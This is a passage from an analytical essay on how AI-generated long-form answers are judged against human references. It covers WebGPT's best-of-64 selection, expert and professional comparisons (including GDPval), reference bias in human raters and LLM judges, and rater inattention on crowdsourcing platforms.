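WebGPT's wins also depended on many attempts. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained to predict raters' preferences, picked the one to submit. The demonstrators submitted one answer each. Raters preferred the selected answers to single attempts by the same model 68% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, a single attempt would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37% of the time. Xu and colleagues later pooled 637 decided comparisons between demonstrators and three versions of WebGPT,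 and found that the demonstrators had won 61%.

Selecting from 64 attempts is legitimate if users would receive the selected answer. But the test then compares a person's single answer with a process that generates 64 answers and selects one using a model of what this kind of rater likes.

### Experts in seven fields

Most raters in these studies had no special knowledge of the topics. Xu and colleagues instead hired 13 experts in seven fields to compare answers within their own field. The questions came from ELI5 and from AskHistorians, a Reddit forum with much stricter standards for answers. The researchers asked GPT-3's text-davinci-002 for a long answer to each question, with examples and, where necessary, references. All the questions were posted from July to December 2021, after the model's training data ended.

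Seventy-five pairs compared the model's answer with a highly upvoted human answer, and another 65 compared a highly upvoted human answer with one that had fewer votes. Experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair and were paid $3.25 per pair. In fields with two or three experts, each expert judged every pair, which brought the total to 260 judgments. The counts below are calculated from the researchers' published percentages.

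| Field (number of experts) | Model preferred to human answer | Higher-voted human answer preferred to lower-voted |
|---|---|---|
| Economics (2) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Law (1) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Physics (2) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Technology (1) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Biology (3) | 16 of 30 (53%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Chemistry (1) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
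| History (3) | 11 of 45 (24%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Average of the seven fields | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| All judgments together | 78 of 145 (54%) | 74 of 115 (64%) |

Xu and colleagues report the average of the fields, 61.8%, as a slight preference for the model. That average gives one law expert's ten judgments the same weight as 45 judgments in history. If every judgment counts equally, the model's share falls to 54%. With only 75 different questions, the usual sampling error is around 5 points, so the pooled result is compatible with no preference. Both averages are valid measures of different things, but the large differences between fields are more informative than either.

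The right-hand column shows that votes are a weak sign of quality. Experts preferred the higher-voted answer in 64% of their judgments, and in physics and technology they agreed with the voters no more often than chance. Similarly, the crowdworkers in *TuringAdvice* preferred the top reply to the second 59% of the time. The experts agreed with one another on only about 80% of pairs, so even a perfect guide to quality wouldn't match every judgment, but 64% is still low. A "top-voted answer" is therefore probably closer to an ordinary good reply than to the best of a dozen.

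The model also won less often in the fields where experts agreed more with the voters. In biology, chemistry and history, experts agreed with the voters at least 70% of the time, and the model won only 32 of 85 judgments, or 38%. In the other four fields, where votes were a poor guide, it won 46 of 60, or 77%. This would fit if voters picked strong references in some fields and fairly ordinary ones in others. With only seven fields and so few questions, it could be a coincidence, and history also differed from the other fields in having the longest and most complex questions and human answers.

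### Professionals against models

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses much stronger references. Fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to contribute tasks were accepted, and their work went through several rounds of review. Patwardhan and colleagues hired other professionals from the same occupation as graders. Each grader saw the request and any accompanying files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained the ranking. Comparisons took more than an hour on average.

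The main results cover 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's work, giving up to 1,980 judgments per model. Two graders of the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie from one and a win or loss from the other as half an agreement. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As models get closer to the references, individual verdicts become less dependable and researchers need more of them.

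In the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) gives much higher figures.

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI's announcement of its newer model GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

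These figures count ties as wins for the model, so any ties put parity above 50%. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a model that wins as often as it loses scores 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore further from parity in 2025 than its 47.6% score suggests. The 2026 results are too high for ties to explain easily. Professionals won only 15.1% of their comparisons with GPT-5.5, so the model won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more of the comparisons were ties.

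The result may not apply to long-form answers, because many GDPval tasks call for something other than prose. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that the models did worst on plain-text work in the 2025 results. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the plain-text comparisons and GPT-5 won 22%, whereas Claude won 45% to 48% with PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. The plain-text tasks also came from different occupations than the others, so the format may not be the cause. Newer models have probably improved on plain text too, but we can't tell by how much from an overall rate of 84.9%.

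### From "preferred to the reference" to "better than humans"

These results support a claim about people in general only if we also assume at least that the raters preferred the answers that were actually better and that the references represent what people write.

WebGPT shows how the first assumption can fail. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' and found them about equally accurate. But the model fell short of human performance on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed around common misconceptions, where 75% of its answers were true. In one failure, it relied on an unreliable source and replied that a person can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues also warn that asking raters to check claims against citations rewards a system for finding sources that look convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

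A preference rate also leaves out how bad the losing answers are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate GPT-5's work in the comparisons it had lost. These raters called the work "acceptable but subpar" nearly half the time and bad or worse about 29% of the time. That 29% includes the roughly 3% of ratings in which they called it catastrophic, for instance because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. A system could win most of its comparisons and still be a poor replacement for a person if its rare failures were much worse than a person's. The study can't show whether this is true of GPT-5, because it didn't collect the same ratings for the human work that had lost.

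In the remaining 23% of ratings, the second group thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. Adding these cases to GPT-5's wins would be a mistake, because the second group reviewed only its losses. Graders who disagree this often would presumably have overturned some of its wins too.

The second assumption, that the references represent what people write, depends mainly on the writers' knowledge, effort and purpose. A Reddit user may have written a reply in two minutes for fun. WebGPT's demonstrators were paid by the hour and spent about 15 minutes on each question, while GDPval's professionals spent about seven hours on each task. A win over Reddit users is evidence about what volunteers write on a forum, but it is little evidence of what the same people would write if paid to spend an afternoon in a library.

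By this standard, GDPval is the strongest evidence that current models can outperform competent people. Its contributors were rigorously selected, so they were probably better than typical members of their professions, and its graders were qualified to notice mistakes. But the requests spelled out the whole task in advance, which seldom happens in real work. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length and left the model to work out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. They didn't ask professionals to work from the shortened instructions, so it is unclear how much worse people would have done.

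None of these studies tested a system against the best that people can write. GDPval came closest, but it used only one professional's work as the reference for each task. A model that beat 85% of professionals' work would beat the best of five professionals' work only 44% of the time, by the same calculation as in the earlier table.

### When an ordinary reference is the right opponent

A defender of the Reddit comparisons could reply that the best possible human answer is irrelevant to most users. Someone who wonders why boats are white is unlikely to consult a naval architect. If their realistic alternative to a chatbot is a forum reply, then even a hasty one is the right opponent, and a system that beats it would leave them better off.

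This reply is sound if the question is whether people would be better off using the system. WebGPT's comparison with Reddit answers was meant to test this. Nakano and colleagues used short instructions because they worried that their own detailed criteria might not match what real users want. The result supports a claim about the service users get, which can be valuable even if it doesn't measure the limits of human ability.

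The reference then has to be what users would have received, and a top-voted answer only approximates that. It may overstate the help people get from a forum, because many questions get no useful reply and datasets such as ELI5 leave those questions out. It may also understate that help, because a forum user can read the whole thread, see other people correct a mistake and ask a follow-up question. Zellers and colleagues considered the most realistic test, posting the machine's advice on Reddit and letting users vote on it. They decided against it because someone with a real problem might have followed harmful advice, believing that a person had written it.

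The right opponent also varies with the user and changes over time. For a question about a medical symptom, the alternative may be a doctor. For someone who already uses a chatbot, it is that chatbot's answer, and a comparison with a human reference would do little to help them decide whether to switch. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that GDPval could eventually replace its human references with the work of increasingly strong models. That would keep the test difficult, but the test would no longer compare models directly with people.

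An employer who gives a model a task that a professional would usually do still needs someone to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But a professional needed 109 minutes to review the result, and would have to do the task from scratch if it wasn't good enough. Using GPT-5's win rate of 39% as the chance that its work would be acceptable, the researchers calculated that trying the model first would be only 1.12 times faster than having a professional do the task alone. If the chance were 84.9% and the times stayed the same, it would be about 2.3 times faster.

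## What changes when raters see a reference answer

A human-written text can influence how raters judge a machine's text even when nobody asks them to choose between the two. The effect depends on whether they rate the human text as one more text of unknown origin or consult it as an answer key.

### Stories rated alone and in pairs

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) studied what happens when raters score a human text and a machine's text together in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. They used short stories, which are at least as open-ended as ELI5 answers.

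The researchers took 200 prompts from a Reddit fiction forum, such as one about a dentist hunted by nine colleagues. They paired each prompt with a story by a person and a story by GPT-2, a 2019 language model they had trained further on stories from the forum. They cut every story to at most 150 words so that neither writer could gain an advantage from length.

Mechanical Turk workers scored each story's grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Three workers rated each item, and no worker took part in more than one experiment. Some workers saw only human stories, one at a time, and others saw only GPT-2 stories. Another group saw the human and GPT-2 stories for a prompt together and rated each one. The team ran the human-only experiment on three different days. Three English teachers also rated all the stories one at a time.

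| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers: human stories alone, range over three days | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Workers: GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers: human stories, shown in pairs | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers: GPT-2 stories, shown in pairs | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers: human stories alone | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
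| Teachers: GPT-2 stories alone | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

When workers rated human and GPT-2 stories separately, they gave both kinds similar scores. Karpinska and colleagues conclude that such ratings don't reliably distinguish the two. The human stories did score significantly higher on some qualities, but these varied by day. They scored higher on coherence and relevance on the first day, on relevance and likability on the second, and on coherence alone on the third. These gaps were at most 0.31 points. A team that ran the test only once could have concluded that GPT-2 matched people on relevance, or on likability, depending on the day.

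When workers rated the stories in pairs, the human stories scored higher by 0.44 points on coherence, 0.79 on relevance and 0.49 on likability, all with *p* below 0.001. The tests treat the 600 ratings of each kind of story as independent, although each story received three ratings and some workers rated many stories. The true *p*-values are therefore larger, but the lack of independence probably can't explain a gap as wide as 0.79. Grammar scores were almost identical, and the teachers also found no difference in grammar.

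The gap opened because GPT-2's scores fell while the human stories' scores didn't rise. GPT-2 scored 0.43 points lower on coherence, 0.74 lower on relevance and 0.43 lower on likability than when it was rated alone. Different workers did the two tasks, which may account for some of the difference. The fall in likability is the least certain, because the human stories' own likability score varied by 0.36 from one day to another.

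Pairing also didn't help workers agree about individual stories. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.20 or lower for every quality in the paired task. For the relevance of GPT-2's stories, it was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when those stories appeared alone. Seeing both texts made the difference between the two sources clearer on average, but a single worker's score for a single story remained almost uninformative.

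### Raters who bring their own standard

The teachers did not see the stories in pairs, but they still rated the human stories higher, by 0.65 points on coherence, 1.28 on relevance and 0.73 on likability. Three more teachers, hired through Upwork, also preferred the human stories on all three measures.

The teachers' ratings don't show that experts don't need a reference, because each teacher rated both kinds of story. They had already read 200 human stories when they started on GPT-2's a week later, whereas the workers who saw GPT-2's stories alone had never seen the human ones. The teachers reported having to readjust their scale, and said that rating GPT-2's stories would have been easier with the human text alongside.

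*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) reports a similar test in the opposite order. Three teachers rated 200 GPT-2 stories and then, without a break, 200 stories written by people. When reviewers asked why the stories weren't mixed, the researchers hired three different teachers to rate all 400 in random order, still one per page.

| Teachers' ratings | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
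|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate batches: human stories | 3.76 | 4.29 | 3.35 | 3.78 |
| Separate batches: GPT-2 stories | 3.56 | 3.19 | 2.38 | 2.59 |
| Mixed: human stories | 3.89 | 4.35 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| Mixed: GPT-2 stories | 3.88 | 3.49 | 2.37 | 2.89 |

Mixing had no consistent effect on the gap, which grew from 0.97 to 1.34 on relevance, shrank from 1.10 to 0.86 on coherence, and halved on likability. With only three teachers in each group, these changes may just reflect differences between individual teachers.

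The two studies together allow a cleaner comparison, because the teachers in each rated a different kind of story first. Chiang and Lee's teachers gave GPT-2's stories 3.19 for coherence before seeing any of the human stories, while Karpinska and colleagues' teachers gave the human stories 4.38 before seeing any of GPT-2's. The gap is 1.19 points for coherence and 1.44 for relevance. These figures are rough, because the teachers and prompts differed, but they suggest that the teachers already had a standard in mind, presumably from years of marking students' work.

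### Calibration or contrast

Workers may have rated GPT-2's stories lower when they appeared beside human ones because the human stories calibrated the workers' scale. A worker who reads only incoherent stories may start giving 4 to the better ones, and seeing a competent story on the same page reminds them what a 4 should look like. Karpinska and colleagues favour this explanation. If it is right, the paired scores are more accurate than the separate ones.

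The alternative is that a contrast effect distorts the paired scores, making a text seem worse than it is because the text beside it is good. According to Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, one widely used method shows raters each machine translation in isolation, partly so that a system doesn't score unfairly low because its output often appeared next to strong translations.

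The existing results slightly favor calibration over a simple contrast effect. When workers rated GPT-2's stories alongside human ones, their scores for the relevance and likability of GPT-2's stories came within 0.2 points of the teachers' scores. A simple contrast effect should also have raised the human stories' scores, but those didn't rise. Another possible explanation is that comparing two stories made careless workers read more closely.

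An experiment could separate calibration from contrast by changing the companion text and by calibrating raters without one. Suppose a weak story scores 3.4 for relevance when shown alone and 2.7 when shown beside a good human story, roughly as GPT-2's did. Researchers could train some raters on scored examples of every quality and test them the next day. The two explanations then predict different scores for the same weak story.

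| How raters see the weak story | Calibration predicts | Contrast predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without training | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Beside a good story, without training | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Alone, after training | about 2.7 | about 3.4 |
| Beside an equally weak story, after training | about 2.7 | about 3.4 |

The experiment should randomly assign raters to these conditions and include stories deliberately damaged to different degrees, for instance by swapping sentences. If seeing a good story calibrates raters, they should become better at ranking the damaged stories, whereas a contrast effect could simply lower all the damaged stories' scores.

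The distinction matters less in an A/B test than when raters score two systems separately, with a human answer beside each system's answer. In an A/B test, raters still prefer the better answer if contrast exaggerates the gap between the two. In separate scoring, if system A's answers appear next to excellent references and system B's next to mediocre ones, contrast could put B ahead even if A is better. Researchers therefore need to use the same reference for each question with both systems.

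### When the human text may not be better

Karpinska and colleagues expected the human stories to score higher and treated them as an approximate upper limit. They judged each rating procedure partly by whether it gave those stories higher scores. The expectation was reasonable for their version of GPT-2, whose stories often strayed from the prompt almost immediately, and the teachers' scores supported it.

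The same check would be unreliable with current models. If raters gave a current model's answers and the human references equal scores, they might have missed a difference, or the two might be equally good. Raters have even preferred some systems' work to that of professionals. A weak human reference could also raise the model's scores, the opposite of the 2021 effect, either by contrast or by lowering raters' expectations.

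Researchers can test raters without assuming that people write better than machines. They can take a good answer from any source and make a copy with a known fault, such as a false claim or paragraphs in the wrong order. They can then check whether raters score the copy lower. A pairing procedure is an improvement if it makes raters better at this.

### The reference as an answer key

Raters who use the reference as an answer key may reward an answer for resembling the reference. Most of the evidence from human raters comes from machine translation, where raters who can't read the original language often compare the machine's version with a human translation.

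Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, concluded that the reference biases raters strongly. They used machine translations of 100 Chinese news sentences, each of which also had four professional translations to serve as references. Twenty native English speakers, in four groups of five, judged all 100 machine translations on a five-point scale for how much of the reference's meaning they expressed. Each group saw a different set of references. Another five raters, who knew Chinese, used the original sentences instead.

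The four groups judged the same output, but their average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Raters who shared a reference agreed slightly more (kappa 0.197) than raters who had different ones (0.163). The researchers had picked sentences for which the machine's wording was much closer to some references than to others, which should make any bias easier to see.

One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters who saw the reference "But all this is beyond your control" gave it an average score of 3.4, while the averages from raters who saw the other three references were 2.0, 2.0 and 2.8. Fomicheva and Specia attribute the lower scores to differences in wording, but one of the references that led to a low score was "However, not everything is up to you to decide", which implies that the listener can decide some things. The translation doesn't mean the same as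 that reference, so raters who marked it down may have been following their instructions correctly.

A year later, Ma and colleagues found that the 2016 analysis had drawn its random samples incorrectly and reported confidence intervals that were too narrow. The corrected intervals for the two kappas overlap. Ma and colleagues also point out that the four groups' averages covered a range of 0.76 points, while individual raters with the same reference differed by as much as 0.97.

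That last comparison is a weaker objection than it seems, because the average of five raters should vary much less than one rater's scores. Judging by the spread within the groups, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of four such averages. The observed gap of 0.76 points suggests that the choice of reference affected the scores, whether through its wording or its meaning.

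Ma and colleagues then tested the effect of wording more directly. Professional translators corrected each machine translation without seeing the reference. They kept the machine's wording wherever it was right, so the corrected version differs only where there was an error. Crowdworkers scored the machine translations from 0 to 100, once against the ordinary reference and once against the corrected version, with at least 15 judgments of each translation. If raters punished unfamiliar wording, good translations that differed from the ordinary reference would score low against it and high against the corrected version.

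That rarely happened. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885 for the 100 Chinese sentences and 0.854 for 70 sentences translated from English into Spanish. BLEU, which matches words, had correlations of only 0.399 and 0.588 with the scores against the corrected versions. This is good evidence that people, unlike BLEU, can mostly ignore differences in wording. A small bias is still possible, and a penalty that lowered every score equally wouldn't affect the correlation.

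There were two clear exceptions. In one, a good translation from Chinese scored low because the reference contained a mistake. In the other, the machine's Spanish translation of "a straightforward man" meant "a simple man", while the reference meant "a sincere man". Both translations are acceptable, but a rater who saw only the reference had no way of knowing that.

This kind of exception could be common with long-form answers. A translator has to convey what the original sentence says, but a good explanation of baldness may leave out the reference's theory and give a different one. Recognising paraphrases doesn't help a rater see that such an answer is just as good. When researchers tell raters to count how much of the reference's key information each answer contains, as the LFQA-E team did, favouring similar content is part of the task. The verdicts then show which answer covers more of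 the reference, which may not be the answer a reader would prefer.

### What references do for LLM judges

Researchers have measured the effect of a reference answer more often on LLM judges than on human raters. For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four people's preferences on each of 1,752 pairs of model responses, without showing them the human-written reference. The researchers then had LLM judges choose between the same responses, with and without the reference, and counted how often each judge matched the majority of three people.

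| Judge | All tasks: without → with reference | Questions about a supplied passage | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% → 62.6% | 54.8% → 63.1% | 60.0% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% → 66.4% | 63.6% → 67.8% | 65.5% → 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% → 67.9% | 64.8% → 73.0% | 65.3% → 62.5% |
| Smallest Llama 3.1 | 58.7% → 56.8% | 49.5% → 47.2% | 59.9% → 56.5% |

GPT-4 had the largest overall gain, a modest 3.2 points. There wasn't much room for improvement, though, because the fourth person matched the majority of the other three only 67.0% of the time. The three stronger judges gained most on tasks where a passage determined the answer and nothing in brainstorming, where many different responses are good. The exact figures for each kind of task are uncertain because each had only about 40 instructions on average. The smallest model got worse overall, perhaps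 because it couldn't use the extra text well.

References written by people helped the judges more than references written by GPT-4 Turbo. But when Lyu and colleagues asked the same judges to compare model responses directly with the human-written ones, every judge strongly preferred the models' responses. The researchers attributed this to style. They had no human judgments of those comparisons, though, so the models' responses may sometimes have been better.

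A reference can make judgments much worse if the task allows many good responses. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak had an LLM judge look for errors in news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences it left alone. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| What the judge saw with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
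|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.565 | 80% |
| A human-written reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The original article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Showing the judge a good reference summary alongside the article undid most of the benefit of showing the article. The judge tended to flag true statements that the reference omitted. But on questions with a single correct answer, the reference alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for background material and 0.645 for neither. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it states the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many acceptable answers. They tested this on one collection of summaries with one judge, but the results in *HREF* are consistent with their conclusion.

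### When the reference is wrong

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 LLM judges false reference answers. They replaced each correct answer, typically a person or a scientific term, with another of the same type. They told the judges to grade by the reference, so an answer that matched the false reference should have counted as correct.

Many model judges relied on prior knowledge rather than the reference. On a set of science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. The drop was smaller, 22 points, when the false reference was plausible. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the version that doesn't.

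Lee and colleagues treat ignoring the reference as a failure, which it is if the reference contains newer information than the judge has. But if the reference is mistaken, a judge that ignores it may be right. GPT-5's high score means that nearly every mistake in an answer key would carry over into its verdicts. Checking the references is therefore more important when judges follow them closely. The study used short factual answers, so it doesn't show how judges handle a long reference that is mostly right.

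*Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that writing their own reference answer helps judges catch wrong answers when they know the right one. But a judge that is confident in a wrong answer will grade against it and mark correct answers down.

### When to show a reference, and what to show instead

Including a human-written answer in a rating task is useful, especially if the raters are inexperienced and unsure what deserves a 4. Raters shouldn't know which answer is human, and researchers should report its scores alongside the systems' scores. A human answer is usually unnecessary in an A/B test between two systems, because raters already have two answers to compare.

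Showing raters a reference answer is most useful when a good answer has to contain particular facts, the raters may not know them, and experts have checked the reference. Hiding it is better when the aim is to find out what readers prefer, since ordinary readers won't have a reference. Hiding it is also better when good answers can differ in substance or when nobody has checked the reference, and both problems apply to using a highly upvoted Reddit reply.

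Researchers can measure how much a reference influences raters by asking them to choose before and after reading it, then calculating the share who change their choice. The reference has helped raters who switch to the answer with fewer errors, and misled those who switch to an answer that resembles it but doesn't have fewer errors.

Raters who need help with facts can often use sources instead of a reference answer. Fomicheva and Specia recommend judging translations against the original text, and Kumar and colleagues' judge benefited far more from the article being summarized than from the reference summary. For a long-form answer, the equivalent is a set of reliable documents, or the quoted passages that WebGPT's raters could read. With sources, a rater can confirm a true statement that the reference omits.

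Another option is to replace the reference with a list of required facts. For the question about Oreos and bread, the list might say that an Oreo is drier than the air and takes up water, and that bread dries out or its starch stiffens. The rater checks each answer for these points. The reference's suggestion to keep a slice of bread with the cookies isn't on the list, so the rater doesn't mark an answer down for leaving it out. Because the list allows either explanation for the bread, the rater can also accept one that the original reply didn't give.

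Kumar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for lists. When they told an LLM judge what requirements an answer had to meet, it reported 3.59 fewer nonexistent errors per error-free answer, the largest reduction from any of the four kinds of information they tried. Only the source material helped it find more real errors. Human raters might not benefit in the same way, although the teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study did ask for a standard set of criteria.

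Whoever writes a list has to anticipate the acceptable alternatives, because a list based on one theory of baldness would fail a good account of another. Answers get credit for including the right facts but not for explaining them clearly, and they lose no credit for false statements about anything else. Researchers who use a list still need to ask separately whether the answer contains errors and which answer the rater prefers overall.

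## Which raters can judge a long answer

Sources and lists of required facts only help raters who use them carefully. To judge a long answer well, a rater has to read it, notice its faults, and know enough about the subject to check its claims. A rater who meets one of these requirements may not meet the others. A biologist in a hurry may skim an answer about cells, and a careful reader who never studied biology may accept a confidently worded mistake.

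Raters who don't read the answers mostly add random votes to an A/B test, but careful raters who can't check the facts may all believe the same plausible error.

### Reading the answers

The time Mechanical Turk recorded for each task was often far too high, because some workers opened many tasks in separate tabs and the clock ran on all of them at once. In their study of short stories, Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between one submission and the next. By this measure, one worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story had averaged 22, with a median of 13. The human-written stories were about 135 words long, so reading one in 13 seconds would require a speed of more than 600 words a minute and leave no time for the four ratings.

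The researchers then removed every worker whose median time was under 40 seconds, which excluded 42% of the ratings on average and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. The rule may have excluded some careful workers, since anyone who read several stories in open tabs and then submitted the ratings together would also show short gaps between submissions. But 40 seconds is well below the average times of the English teachers who rated the same stories, which were 70 seconds for each human story and 87 for each GPT-2 story.

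Inattention on this scale could hide much of a real difference. If 42% of the votes in an A/B test were random, a 70% preference among the remaining votes would shrink to about 62% overall.

The usual entry requirements didn't solve the problem. Workers needed an approval rate above 90%, at least 1,000 approved tasks and a location in an English-speaking country. When Karpinska and colleagues raised the first two to 99% and 10,000 tasks, 35% of the ratings still came from workers who failed the 40-second rule. Researchers rarely reject work, so an estimated 95% of workers had approval rates of 98% or more, and a high rate was little evidence that a worker was careful. Location mattered more. Workers with similar records from countries where English isn't the main language gave the human stories only 3.45 for coherence, and their agreement with one another was close to zero.

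Results also changed from day to day. The team ran one task on three weekdays with new workers each time, keeping the start time, the 200 human-written stories and the entry requirements the same. The table shows the average scores out of 5, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

| Quality | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 2, without workers under 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.00 (0.21) | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.04 |
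| Coherence | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 4.05 (0.13) | 4.33 |
| Relevance | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.74 |
| Likability | 3.37 (0.11) | 3.73 (−0.04) | 3.42 (0.07) | 3.67 |

On the second day, workers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Removing the fast workers raised that day's coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, so careless work probably explains much of the low score. But it doesn't explain all the variation, because the relevance score was lower on the third day than on the first even though agreement was almost the same.

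A few people may have had a large influence on each day's results, because most workers rated only one or two stories while a very small number rated more than half of the stories. Karpinska and colleagues recommend limiting how many items one worker can rate. But the teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, which a limit of one or two would not allow, so the researchers also recommend practice items. An A/B test needs less practice, since raters compare two answers instead of placing each on a scale.

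### Noticing faults

Raters can read every word of a text and still miss what is wrong with it. For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to read five passages each and judge whether a person or a machine had written them. The passages were stories, news articles and recipes of slightly over 100 words. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine passages came from GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when they came from GPT-3.

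Carelessness probably isn't the only cause. Workers had to explain their choices, and the researchers excluded nearly a fifth of participants across all their experiments, for reasons such as copying text from the task or giving vague explanations.

Failing to identify the author also doesn't prove that a worker can't judge quality, because a machine's passage may be as good as a person's. The workers' explanations are more informative, and Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 explanations from workers who had seen GPT-3's passages. Form, such as spelling, grammar and style, accounted for 47% of the reasons, and content for 25%. Some workers treated spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. GPT-3 wrote fluently, so a reader who concentrated on form would have missed most of its errors.

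The researchers then tried three kinds of short training on 1,170 new workers. Written advice about what to look for raised accuracy on GPT-3's passages to 52%. Practising on three passages, with the answer and an explanation after each, raised it to 55%, and practising on pairs of passages raised it to 53%. Only the 55% result was significantly better than no training, and the improvement wasn't significant when stories, news and recipes were tested separately. The practice passages doubled the share of raters' reasons that concerned content, to 50%. A few examples can evidently direct raters' attention to content without making them much better at the task.

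Both models are now very old, but Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* that some people still perform at chance level when detecting newer machine-written text. Raters read 30 magazine and newspaper articles and 30 articles on the same subjects by GPT-4o. Four raters who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Without any training, five raters who often used them for writing flagged 93% of GPT-4o's articles and about 4% of the human ones.

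The same five people judged 300 articles in all, half of them by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Some of the machine-written articles had been reworded or generated with extra instructions to disguise their origin. The majority vote was wrong about one article. Individual raters were less reliable, and one detected only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones.

With only nine raters, the study can't show how common either ability is. But the difference between the groups is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that long experience helps far more than three practice passages. Asking raters how sure they were would not have separated the groups well, because the inexperienced raters' confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5 and the experienced raters' averaged 4.39.

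Experience with chatbots is a disadvantage in an A/B test between a person and a machine, because experienced raters may recognise a chatbot's typical words and tidy conclusions even without labels. They may then vote for or against an answer because a machine wrote it. They may also dislike formulaic writing, which is a legitimate reason to prefer the other answer. Researchers can ask raters how often they use chatbots and, at the end, which answers they thought a machine had written. If the preference appears only among raters who guessed correctly, knowledge of the source may be causing it.

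Planting errors is a more direct way to test whether raters notice faults. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) did this with summaries of science fiction stories. They swapped a name or reversed the meaning in half of the clauses they tested, and asked raters whether the story supported each clause.

| Raters | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification and approval rates above 90% | 62% | 0.15 |
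| Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience | 90% | 0.71 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If raters either knew the answer or guessed, the crowdworkers knew it for 24% of the clauses and the freelancers for 80%.

Raters needed no knowledge beyond the story itself, so the gap must come from skill, effort or both, and the comparison can't separate them. The LongEval team interviewed the freelancers individually and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to take their time with stories of about 5,000 words. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because the crowdworker result comes from an early trial that LongEval describes only briefly. Hiring freelancers also didn't guarantee quality, since three of the nine who took the screening test scored below the required 85%.

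### Checking the claims

Planted errors of this kind are easy to check against a source, but a reader of an ELI5 answer often has only the answer. Krishna and colleagues interviewed the volunteers who had compared answers from their 2021 system with Reddit answers. The volunteers said they were often unfamiliar with the technical topics and found it hard to tell whether an answer was correct. They thought domain experts would judge the facts better. They also struggled with answers that were partly correct and then repeated or contradicted themselves.

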